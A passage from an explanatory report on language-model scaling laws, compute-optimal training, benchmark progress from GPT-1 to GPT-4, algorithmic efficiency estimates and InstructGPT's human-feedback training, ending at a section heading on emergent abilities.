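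OpenAI's warmup lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. This was too long for small models, some of which should have finished training before the warmup ended. These models needed extra tokens to get through it, which made the optimal number of tokens look too high at low compute. As compute increased, the optimal number of tokens therefore seemed to grow more slowly than it really did, and the optimal model size seemed to grow faster.

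Matching the learning-rate decay to each run, which DeepMind had considered very important, lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. Porian and colleagues then reached 0.50 without any decay. Decay lowers the loss but has little effect on which model size is best. When extrapolated to Chinchilla's compute, the group's final formula gave a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's.

These experiments were much smaller than DeepMind's. The researchers also tuned the training settings using models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which could have favoured that ratio. They thought a large bias was unlikely, partly because the same settings gave an exponent of 0.52 on their other dataset.

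Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a simpler explanation for most of the disagreement. OpenAI's parameter counts left out embeddings, which matter mainly in small models, while DeepMind's included them. For DeepMind's models, the total was approximately

total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N excludes embeddings. If N rises from 1 million to 100 million, the total rises only from 5.7 million to 122 million. OpenAI's count would show a 100-fold increase in size where DeepMind's showed a 21-fold one, so the optimal size would appear to grow much faster with compute.

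Pearce and Song used DeepMind's loss formula to generate artificial training curves for models in OpenAI's size range. When they excluded embeddings from the parameter count, the exponent for parameters was between 0.74 and 0.78, close to OpenAI's 0.73. They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and found an exponent of 0.49 with embeddings and 0.74 without.

The two explanations overlap, because many models use the same matrix for their embeddings and their last layer. They differ on how much the counting explains. OpenAI's raw measurements gave an exponent of 0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues lowered to 0.73 by correcting for batch size. Pearce and Song tried to explain the corrected figure and did not examine the warmup. Porian and colleagues started from the raw figure and found that counting the last layer closed less than half of the gap. The experiments in both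 papers end near 0.5, which is strong evidence that the 2020 exponent came from a misleading way of measuring small models.

### An error in DeepMind's loss formula

For Gopher's compute budget, DeepMind's training-curve method gave an optimal size of 67 billion parameters, but its loss formula gave only 40 billion. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced the difference to a mistake in the fitting. DeepMind had not released its data, so they recovered data for 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of points in a published graph. When they refitted the formula to these runs, they got noticeably different constants.

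The program that DeepMind used to find the constants averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. This made the errors so small that the program stopped before the fit was finished, as the DeepMind researchers confirmed. The same fault made the results look far too precise. DeepMind had reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the parameter exponent, but a range that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

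Rounding caused a further problem. The unrounded value of β was 0.2849, and printing it as 0.28 raises the predicted loss from limited text by about 13% for a typical dataset. The corrected formula is:

L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

The table compares what each set of constants implies for Gopher's compute.

| Constants | Predicted loss, Gopher | Predicted loss, Chinchilla | Difference | Best size (billion parameters) |
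|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed in 2022 | 1.993 | 1.937 | 0.057 | 32 |
| Same fit, unrounded | 1.967 | 1.921 | 0.046 | 40 |
| Corrected in 2024 | 2.000 | 1.974 | 0.026 | 72 |

The correction makes the loss formula consistent with DeepMind's other two methods and with the size of Chinchilla. It also halves Chinchilla's predicted advantage over Gopher. With the original constants, even an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.941, worse than Chinchilla's. With the corrected constants, a model of about 2.2 trillion parameters could match Chinchilla on the same 300 billion tokens, but would need almost seven times as much compute as Chinchilla.

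The rule of 20 tokens per parameter held up, but it is less certain for very large training runs. For runs of 10²⁶ FLOP (about 170 times Chinchilla's compute) or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the data were consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found another inconsistency in DeepMind's list of 50 models, which gave each model's parameter count, number of layers and other dimensions. Counts calculated from the dimensions with the standard formula disagreed with the listed counts for every model, by 7.4% on average and by up to 15.2%. A formula with five attention matrices per layer instead of four matched the listed counts for 44 of the 50 models. The best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter with all three sets of counts.

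They then deliberately distorted the parameter counts to test whether the result held. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the best ratio of tokens to parameters, but the ratio stayed constant as compute grew. Adding the same number to every count made the ratio rise or fall with compute, because it changed the counts of small models proportionally more than those of large ones. Leaving out embeddings distorts the counts in a similar way, which fits Pearce and Song's explanation of the 2020 law.

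Other developers have repeated parts of the analysis. Besiroglu and colleagues cite Google's report on PaLM 2, which also found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. The Chinese company DeepSeek found roughly equal growth too, but its results suggested that models trained on better text need fewer tokens per parameter. According to Porian and colleagues, the developers of MiniCPM, a series of small models, preferred more tokens per parameter than DeepMind did. Equal growth therefore has more support than the exact ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, which depends on the text and the training method.

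Meta fitted its own scaling law before choosing the size of its largest Llama 3 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes test runs of 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP, which the company used to predict the best number of tokens for a much larger compute budget. The final model had 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, or 39 tokens per parameter. For the same compute, the 20-token rule would have given about 560 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens.

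### Training past the optimum

The compute-optimal split does not account for the compute needed to run the finished model, which is about 2N operations per token for a dense model of N parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had already noted in 2020 that a smaller model takes less compute to run.

Meta designed its first LLaMA models, which ranged from 7 to 65 billion parameters, mainly to reduce the compute needed to run them. *LLaMA* (2023) argues that the best model for a given level of performance is the one that runs fastest, even if a larger model would take less compute to train. The 65-billion-parameter version was trained on 22 tokens per parameter, close to the compute-optimal ratio, but Meta trained the smaller versions well above that ratio. Llama 2 7B had about 290 tokens per parameter, and Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, had almost 1,900.

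Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked out how far past the optimum a developer should go. They looked for the model size and training tokens that reach a given loss with the least total compute:

6 × N × (training tokens) + 2 × N × (tokens processed in use)

"Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" (2023) gives the example of a developer who could train a compute-optimal model of 13 billion parameters and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens in use. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on more text could reach the same loss with 17% less total compute for training and use.

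This calculation used DeepMind's uncorrected constants. With the corrected ones, the saving is larger. The 13-billion-parameter model needs 260 billion training tokens and the 7-billion-parameter model needs 577 billion:

13 billion: 2.0 × 10²² for training + 5.2 × 10²² for use = 7.2 × 10²² FLOP

7 billion: 2.4 × 10²² for training + 2.8 × 10²² for use = 5.2 × 10²² FLOP

Cutting the model almost in half adds only 19% to training compute, because loss changes slowly near the optimum. Total compute for training and use falls by 28%. The argument for a smaller model depends on a good forecast of demand, since the developer has to choose the size before anyone uses the model. If few people use it, the extra training is wasted.

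It also depends on small models continuing to learn from very large amounts of text. DeepMind had mostly tested ratios of up to about 100 tokens per parameter. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, at ratios from 10 to 10,000. Loss kept falling up to the highest ratio, which they tried only on the smallest model, and up to 1,000 tokens per parameter on the larger models they trained that far. Scores on a broad set of benchmarks improved as loss fell. However, a formula fitted only to runs with ordinary ratios overestimated the benefit of the additional text.

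Meta trained Llama 3 8B far past the compute-optimal point to get a smaller model. Training took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, enough for a compute-optimal model of 77 billion parameters. By the corrected loss formula, a compute-optimal model of about 33 billion parameters would match Llama 3 8B's loss with less than a fifth of that compute. Llama 3 8B is a quarter of that size and saves about 50 billion operations on each token in use, which offsets the extra training compute after some 12 trillion tokens. The true number is probably higher, because the formula is likely to overestimate the benefit of more text at such a high ratio of tokens to parameters.

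Developers can have reasons besides compute to prefer a small model. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* lists the memory limits of graphics processors and ease of deployment, which affects how many customers adopt a model. Developers can also sometimes extend a training run beyond its original budget, and giving an existing model more text is easier than starting again with a larger one.

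For mixture-of-experts models, the ratio of training tokens to parameters depends heavily on which parameters are counted. Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 tokens for each of its trillion parameters, slightly below the compute-optimal ratio for a dense model, but about 480 for each of the 32 billion parameters it uses to process each token.

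## What larger models could do

In 2018, using a language model for a new task meant fine-tuning it on thousands of labelled examples. By 2023, millions of people were using one by typing a question. Test scores rose a great deal over the same years, but they depend on how the questions are worded as well as on the model.

### From fine-tuning to prompting

GPT-1 and BERT needed fine-tuning for each task. After fine-tuning, GPT-1 reached 86.5% accuracy on Story Cloze, a test in which a model chooses the more sensible of two endings for a short story. BERT-Large scored 69.0 out of 100 on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, after fine-tuning on about 125,000 examples.

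OpenAI tested GPT-2 without training it for each task, which researchers call zero-shot use. In one test, LAMBADA, the model had to predict the last word of passages. People can guess this word from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone. OpenAI reported that GPT-2 got 63.2% right, above the previous record of 59.2% but far below the 95% or more that people manage. It did much worse at recalling facts, correctly answering about 4% of Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google.

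With GPT-3, OpenAI introduced few-shot prompting on a large scale. The user writes worked examples into the prompt, such as English phrases followed by their French translations, and ends with a new English phrase. The model continues the pattern by translating the new phrase. Its parameters stay the same, so the examples affect only its answer to that prompt. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at once, usually enough for 10 to 100 examples.

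GPT-3 correctly answered 64.3% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with 64. T5-11B, which Google researchers had fine-tuned to answer questions from memory, reached 50.1%. On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task, slightly above BERT-Large but below the best fine-tuned system, which scored 89.0.

Few-shot prompting saved a lot of labelling but often gave worse results than fine-tuning. On Story Cloze, GPT-3 scored 83.2% without examples and 87.7% with 70 examples. The higher score was barely better than that of the fine-tuned GPT-1, a model 1,500 times smaller.

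A model given examples in its prompt may learn the task from them or only recognise one it met in training. Brown and colleagues tested this by putting a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and asking GPT-3 for the original word. GPT-3 solved 8% of these puzzles without examples, 45% with one and 67% with 100. Such puzzles are rare in ordinary text, so the model probably learned this task from the prompt. But a few dozen sentence pairs cannot teach a language, so translation examples must mainly show the model which of its existing abilities to use.

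### Step-by-step answers and chat assistants

Few-shot prompts worked poorly for problems that take several steps. Google researchers found that large models did much better when the examples in the prompt included the reasoning as well as the answer. For example, if someone buys three packs of eight pens and gives away five, the model first writes that 3 × 8 = 24 and then that 24 − 5 = 19. The model can use each result it has written to predict the next step, so it does not have to produce the final answer all at once.

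PaLM solved 56.5% of the school mathematics word problems in GSM8K when it was shown examples worked step by step, but fewer than a fifth when the examples gave only the answers. Smaller versions solved fewer. *LLaMA* lists scores of 4.1% for the version of PaLM with 8 billion parameters and 33.0% for the one with 62 billion.

Using more computation when answering also raised scores. LLaMA-65B solved 50.9% of the same problems with one attempt at each, and 69.7% when Meta's researchers generated 100 answers to each problem and took the most common one.

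ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made prompts with worked examples unnecessary for most purposes. OpenAI had trained the underlying model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, so users could say what they wanted and ask for changes. GPT-4 followed in March 2023. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which most US states use to license lawyers, while GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, scored 213. The pass mark is usually about 270.

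### GPT-3 at eight sizes

OpenAI trained eight versions of GPT-3, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. Comparing them shows what extra parameters added when the amount of text stayed the same, although the larger versions also took more compute. The table gives few-shot scores on four tests, and the last column shows how often readers correctly judged whether a person or the model had written a news article.

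| Parameters (billions) | TriviaQA (%) | HellaSwag (%) | Two-digit addition (%) | ANLI, round 1 (%) | Readers' accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 7.0 | 33.5 | 2.0 | 32.1 | 76 |
| 0.35 | 16.3 | 43.1 | 4.1 | 32.5 | 61 |
| 0.76 | 26.5 | 51.3 | 3.5 | 30.9 | 68 |
| 1.3 | 32.1 | 54.9 | 4.5 | 32.5 | 62 |
| 2.7 | 42.3 | 62.9 | 8.9 | 33.5 | 62 |
| 6.7 | 51.6 | 67.3 | 11.9 | 33.1 | 60 |
| 13 | 57.5 | 71.3 | 55.5 | 33.3 | 55 |
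| 175 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 100 | 36.8 | 52 |

Scores rose smoothly with size on TriviaQA and on HellaSwag, which asks for the best ending to a story or set of instructions. Translation also improved steadily in all six language directions tested. But the gains from each tenfold increase in parameters got smaller. Going from 125 million to 1.3 billion added 25 percentage points on TriviaQA, while going from 13 billion to 175 billion added 14.

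Accuracy on two-digit addition improved very little up to 6.7 billion parameters and then jumped. To check whether the largest model had memorised sums, Brown and colleagues searched its training text for 2,000 three-digit additions from their tests and found only 17. The model often made mistakes by failing to carry a 1, which also suggests it was calculating.

Some tests stayed hard at every size. ANLI is a set of questions, collected in rounds, that earlier models got wrong. Each question gives two statements and asks whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Guessing gives 33%, and the seven smaller versions of GPT-3 did no better. The largest reached only 36.8% in the first round, although in the third it closed almost half the gap between guessing and the best fine-tuned system.

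Progress was also slow on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions from English exams for Chinese school students. On the high-school questions, few-shot scores rose from about 34% for the smallest version to 46.8% for the largest. The best fine-tuned system scored 90.0%, and even GPT-1 had reached 57% after fine-tuning.

On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than chance. Brown and colleagues suspected that reading only from left to right made it worse at comparing two passages or rereading a long one. They thought a model like BERT might do better at these tasks, but did not train a large one.

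### Telling GPT-3's articles from human ones

For the news study, Brown and colleagues took 25 headlines and subtitles from the website Newser. They gave each model three earlier news articles as examples and had it write an article of about 200 words for each headline. A program selected the outputs so the researchers could not pick the best ones. About 80 people in the United States judged each model's articles, mixed with the real ones. The accuracy figures exclude "I don't know" answers.

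Readers correctly judged whether a person or a model had written an article 76% of the time with the smallest model and 52% with the largest. The uncertainty range for the largest was 49% to 54%, so the study found no clear sign that readers could do better than guessing. They recognised deliberately bad articles 86% of the time, so they were paying attention. Accuracy generally fell as models grew, but readers did better with the 760-million-parameter model than with the one half its size, perhaps partly because different people judged each model.

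Readers were no better at identifying machine-written articles when the articles were longer. In a second experiment, with 12 Reuters stories and GPT-3 articles of about 500 words, accuracy was again 52%. For the most convincing GPT-3 article, about a split in the United Methodist Church, 12% of the judgements were correct, compared with 61% for the least convincing.

The study measured whether articles sounded human, not whether they were true. GPT-3 had no information about the events beyond the headline, subtitle and its training text, so it made up the details. Brown and colleagues listed factual errors, repetition and odd phrasing as possible signs of machine writing, but readers often missed them. The participants were ordinary members of the public, and earlier research suggested that detection software could do better than people.

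### MMLU and LAMBADA scores from GPT-3 to Llama 2

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU because models were quickly mastering easier tests. Students collected its 15,908 questions, which range from elementary mathematics to professional law. The prompt gives up to five solved questions from the same subject, then a new question with four possible answers. The model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D it gives the highest probability.

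Random guessing scores 25%, and crowd workers with no special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, using the scores of the top 5% of people taking the real exams where those scores were available and educated guesses where they weren't.

| Model | Date | Parameters (billions) | MMLU, five-shot (%) | LAMBADA, zero-shot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
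| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 | 43.9 | 76.2 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Oct 2021 | 530 | – | 76.6 |
| Gopher | Dec 2021 | 280 | 60.0 | 74.5 |
| Chinchilla | Mar 2022 | 70 | 67.6 | 77.4 |
| PaLM | Apr 2022 | 540 | 69.3 | – |
| LLaMA-65B | Feb 2023 | 65 | 63.4 | – |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | Undisclosed | 86.4 | – |
| Llama 2 70B | Jul 2023 | 70 | 68.9 | – |

The developers of GPT-4 and Llama 2 reported those models' scores themselves. If a model knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, GPT-3's score of 43.9% would mean that it knew about a quarter of the answers. By the same calculation, Chinchilla would have known 57% and GPT-4 82%. Progress was faster than forecasters had expected. In 2021, 73 forecasters predicted, on average, that the best score would reach 63.4% by June 2023. Hoffmann and colleagues reported 67.6% for Chinchilla more than a year earlier than that.

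GPT-3's knowledge was very uneven. It scored 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, and its lowest scores were mainly in subjects that require calculation. It could complete a list of the rules for the order of arithmetic operations but answered 3 when given (1 + 1) × 2. Its stated probabilities of being right differed from its actual accuracy by up to 24 percentage points in some subjects.

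LAMBADA scores rose strongly among the smaller versions of GPT-3, from 42.7% at 125 million parameters to 72.5% at 13 billion, but hardly changed from GPT-3 to later models. Megatron-Turing NLG had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 and scored only 0.4 points higher. Chinchilla beat GPT-3 by almost 24 points on MMLU but by only 1.2 points on LAMBADA.

Part of the reason is the zero-shot format. Nothing in the prompt indicates that the missing text must be a single word that ends the sentence, so the model also assigns probability to longer continuations. Brown and colleagues therefore turned the passages into fill-in-the-blank questions with worked examples, which raised GPT-3's score from 76.2% to 86.4%. The smallest version's score fell from 42.7% to 22.0%, probably because it could not follow the new format. But Megatron-Turing NLG scored only 87.2% with examples, so the format does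 not fully explain why the larger model gained so little.

### Differences in prompts and training text

On the high-school questions in RACE, a reading-comprehension test, GPT-3 scored 46.8%, Gopher 71.6% and Chinchilla 82.3%. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that GPT-3's score was not comparable with the other two, because OpenAI and DeepMind used different prompts.

In OpenAI's format, the prompt contains the article and the question but not the possible answers. Testers calculate how likely the model is to produce each answer and correct for how likely that answer would be without the article. Later models gained little in this format. Megatron-Turing NLG scored 47.9%, and in zero-shot tests PaLM scored 49.1% and LLaMA-65B 51.6%. Gopher and Chinchilla used the same prompts as each other, so the 11-point difference between them is better evidence of progress than the 25-point difference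 between GPT-3 and Gopher.

MMLU scores also depend heavily on a model's training data. Gopher scored 16 points higher than GPT-3 on MMLU but only 0.3 points higher on HellaSwag, and it was no better on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. LLaMA-65B did better than Chinchilla on most common-sense tests but four points worse on MMLU. Meta's researchers suggested that books could explain both results. LLaMA's training data included only 177 gigabytes of books and academic papers, while DeepMind and Google had used up to 2 terabytes of books. Meta's researchers did not test this explanation by training a model on more books, but it fits the results well.

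Fine-tuning could also make up for a large difference in size. UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model based on T5 and fine-tuned on other question sets, scored 48.9% on MMLU, five points more than GPT-3.

### Test questions in the training data

A model trained on much of the web may have seen the questions used to test it. OpenAI tried to remove text that overlapped with its tests before training GPT-3, but a bug in the filter left some of it in. OpenAI found the bug after training, when retraining the model would have cost too much.

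"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" measured how overlap between the tests and the training data affected GPT-3's scores. For most tests, it marked a question as suspect if it shared a sequence of 13 words with the training data. It then compared GPT-3's score on the whole test with its score on the unmarked questions. If the model had memorised answers, it should do worse on the unmarked questions.

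In a quarter of the tests, the filter marked more than half of the questions as possibly present in the training data, but most scores hardly changed without them. Many matches were harmless. In three reading tests, the filter marked over 90% of the questions because the training data contained the passages, but the researchers found none of the question-and-answer pairs in the cases they checked. In a test of spelling words backwards, some matches were palindromes such as "kayak".

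Two tests gave more reason for concern. PIQA has questions about everyday physical situations, and the filter marked 29% of them as suspect. GPT-3 scored three points lower without them. A model 25 times smaller, which could memorise much less, showed a similar drop, so the suspect questions may just have been easier. In the Winograd test, which also involves working out what pronouns refer to, 132 of the 273 questions were in the training data in another form, and removing the suspect questions lowered the score by 2.6 points. Brown and colleagues marked both results with an asterisk. They left out several other tests because almost all of their text was in the training data.

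A weakness of the method is that the clean questions may be easier or harder than the suspect ones for unrelated reasons, which could hide the effect of memorisation or create the appearance of one. Brown and colleagues thought it unlikely that such differences would cancel out the effect of memorisation on so many tests at once.

These checks covered GPT-3 and its own set of tests, so they are of little use for judging later MMLU scores. Students compiled MMLU from free online sources, including practice exams, so web crawls could easily contain its questions. Later models also trained on several times as much text as GPT-3. Memorised questions may therefore account for some of the rise in MMLU scores, but probably not most of it, because the same models also improved on many other tests.

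### Tests that reach their ceiling

A test stops being useful once most models get nearly everything right. GLUE, a set of language tasks, appeared in 2018, and the best models outscored people on it about a year later. Researchers replaced it with the harder SuperGLUE in 2019, and T5 came close to human performance within about a year. MMLU stayed useful for longer, but GPT-4 came within four points of the estimated expert level two and a half years after the test appeared. Leading models have since passed 90%. By 2026, neither MMLU nor LAMBADA could distinguish between the best models, and developers were using harder tests.

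## How much of the improvement came from size

Language models improved between 2018 and 2023 for at least four reasons. They had more parameters, developers trained them on more text, methods got better, and developers began to train them further after the main training run. Most new models combined several of these changes. GPT-3, for example, had about 1,500 times as many parameters as GPT-1. It was trained on only three or four times as many tokens in total, but on about 240 times as much distinct text, because GPT-1 was trained on the same books 100 times.

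A few comparisons come close to isolating one cause of improvement. The eight versions of GPT-3 differed in size but were trained on the same amount of text. Chinchilla used about as much compute as Gopher and beat it mainly because it was a smaller model trained on more text. The effects of better methods and later training are harder to separate from the effect of size, partly because some methods help large models more than small ones.

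### How fast methods improved

Researchers usually measure a better method by how much it reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss. Halving that compute is equivalent to doubling the compute available. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated how quickly such reductions built up from 2012 to 2023. They collected results for more than 400 models on three standard test texts, two of them from Wikipedia. The analysis needed each model's perplexity, publication date, parameter count and training dataset size, which they could find for 231 of the models.

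They started from DeepMind's loss formula and assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data, which grow at steady rates:

effective parameters = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

effective data = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates of progress. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (a + b) years. The team compared about 90 versions of this model by leaving out one language model at a time and predicting its result from the others. The version they chose accounted for about 91% of the variation in the left-out results.

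By one estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction each year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. At the central rate, better methods would have reduced the compute needed about 45-fold in the 46 months between GPT-1 and PaLM, while training compute grew about 30,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, better methods would account for 27% of the combined growth. Given the uncertainty in the halving time alone, their share could be from 18% to 41%.

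Ho and colleagues also compared pairs of models to estimate how much each change contributed to the newer model's lower perplexity. Their method, which uses Shapley values, adds the changes to the older model in different orders and averages the effect of each one. The older models in the table include recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time. The LSTM, an improved recurrent network, was the leading design before the transformer.

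| Older model | Newer model | Larger model (%) | Larger dataset (%) | Better methods (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 49 | 32 | 19 |
| LSTM, 2016 | GPT-3 | 64 | 25 | 11 |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-2 | 49 | 46 | 5 |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 57 | 36 | 7 |
| Transformer, 2018 | Gopher | 56 | 31 | 13 |

Overall, they attributed 60–95% of the improvement to larger models and datasets, and 5–40% to better methods. More parameters contributed the most in every row of the table, but larger datasets also contributed a lot, even before Chinchilla.

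The analysis cannot cleanly separate the effects of better methods and larger models. Researchers tended to introduce both at the same time, so some of the improvement attributed to one may come from the other. The formula includes the amount of training text but not its quality, so gains from better text count as gains from better methods. The analysis also excludes training after the main run.

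Other estimates vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites yearly savings from 3-fold to 60-fold. A later study led by Ho, cited in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), used benchmark scores and estimated about 6-fold. Training after the main run can also raise benchmark scores, so a higher figure is not surprising.

### Whether the savings depend on scale

Ho's team extended its trend across 2014 to 2023 and calculated a total saving of about 22,000-fold. No pair of models in the data showed a saving that large. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated where the saving could have come from.

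Researchers changed the components of a small transformer one at a time and measured how much compute it needed to reach a fixed loss. Most improvements reduced the compute by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenizers raises the total to a factor of about 76, which is still almost 300 times too small to explain the estimated overall gain in efficiency.

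The missing factor could come from methods that save more at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. Most later changes to the transformer saved about the same proportion at every size they tested. Extending these trends to a typical large training run of 2023, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gives three factors:

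- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with transformers
- 3.7-fold from replacing OpenAI's 2020 scaling law with Chinchilla's
- 2.6-fold from everything else they included

Multiplied together, the factors come to about 3,360-fold. The first two, which both depend on scale, account for 88% of this in logarithmic terms.

The extrapolation is very long, because the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and a compute-optimal run for that size takes only about 10¹⁷ FLOP. A small error in the estimate of how fast LSTMs improve with compute could therefore change the total substantially. But if the explanation is right, much of the saving existed only at high compute, so a developer in 2023 could not have used all the new methods to train a tiny model to the level of a large one.

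The measured improvement also depends on which older method is the baseline. In the same analysis, the advantage of mixture-of-experts transformers over LSTMs grows by 63% a year as training compute increases, but their advantage over dense transformers stays at twofold. GPT-1 was already a transformer, so the 352-fold item isn't part of the growth from 2018 to 2023. The other two items together come to about 10-fold, or roughly 50-fold with generous allowances for better data and tokenizers. At Ho's central rate, better methods would have reduced the compute needed by about 150-fold from GPT-1 to Llama 2, or by about 19-fold at the slow end of the estimate.

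Scale seems to have remained the main cause of improvement in the best models after 2022. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It related their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, to training compute, release period and developer. Ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Methods shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last periods, or around 3.5 a year. For the best models, however, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance.

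The share of the improvement attributed to size depends on a reported 5,000-fold increase in the compute of the leading models, which looks too high. Mertens and colleagues take a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the best of their first period and GPT-4.5, whose size OpenAI has not published, as the best of their last. If the increase is measured from Llama 2 70B, GPT-4.5 would have taken about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states only that the largest training runs have likely passed 10²⁶ FLOP. If the increase was smaller, methods would account for more of the improvement.

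Methods mattered much more for small models. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15%, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold. Even among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

### InstructGPT and human feedback

Training after the main run can change how useful a model is without making it larger. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested this at OpenAI in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They used GPT-3 models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

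About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers. For each of another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the models, which gave between six and 36 pairs to compare.

OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, a network of 6 billion parameters that gives every answer a score r. For each pair, training reduced the quantity

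−log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(other answer))

where σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. A difference of one point means a 73% chance that a contractor would prefer the higher-scoring answer.

In the last stage, GPT-3 wrote answers to 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the version trained on demonstrations kept the model from drifting towards strange answers that the reward model scored too highly. OpenAI also mixed in some of the original next-token training.

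The contractors then compared answers to prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had not used in training. They preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a model more than 100 times larger, even when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time and to GPT-3 with examples 71% of the time.

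Most of the test prompts came from people using earlier InstructGPT models, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 and got similar results. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the contractors who had produced it.

People's preference for an answer depends on more than the model's abilities. About 57% of the prompts in one of InstructGPT's training sets asked for open-ended writing or ideas, and only 18% involved classification or answering questions. People can easily prefer a small model that does what they asked to a large one that continues the prompt unhelpfully. Feedback training also reduced some errors. When an answer was supposed to use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT models made something up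 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size on TruthfulQA, a test of questions that invite common misconceptions. Feedback training also lowered scores on HellaSwag, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, although continuing some of the original training alongside it greatly reduced these losses.

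*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reports results on a more demanding task, removing offensive words from a sentence in response to written feedback. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters succeeded 38.5% of the time. InstructGPT succeeded 35.6% of the time at the same size, but only 2.5% at about 1.3 billion parameters. Training on human feedback made up for a hundredfold difference in size on everyday requests, but it gave the small model almost none of the large model's ability on this task.

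### Abilities that appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities it calls emergent, meaning that smaller models lack them, larger models have them, and the trend from small models could not be extended to predict them. These are apparent exceptions to gradual improvement with size. If improvement is gradual, tests of small models should show roughly what larger ones will do.

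On a set of arithmetic problems, including three-digit addition, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored near zero, as did versions of Google's LaMDA with fewer than 68 billion. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while the largest versions of GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla did much better. Writing out the steps of a problem helped LaMDA only above roughly 100 billion parameters.

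The largest version of PaLM scored well above chance at comparing a word's meaning in two sentences, although it processes text only from left to right. This counts against OpenAI's suggestion that GPT-3 could not do the task because it had the same limitation.

The size at which a model gains an ability is not fixed. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM did better than chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where two larger models, GPT-3 and the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA, did not. Wei and colleagues suggested better training data and changes to the model as possible reasons. Fine-tuning on instructions at first seemed to help only models with at least 68 billion parameters. Other researchers soon made it work with 11 billion, and OpenAI did so with InstructGPT at 1.3 billion.

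### How all-or-nothing scoring can create a jump

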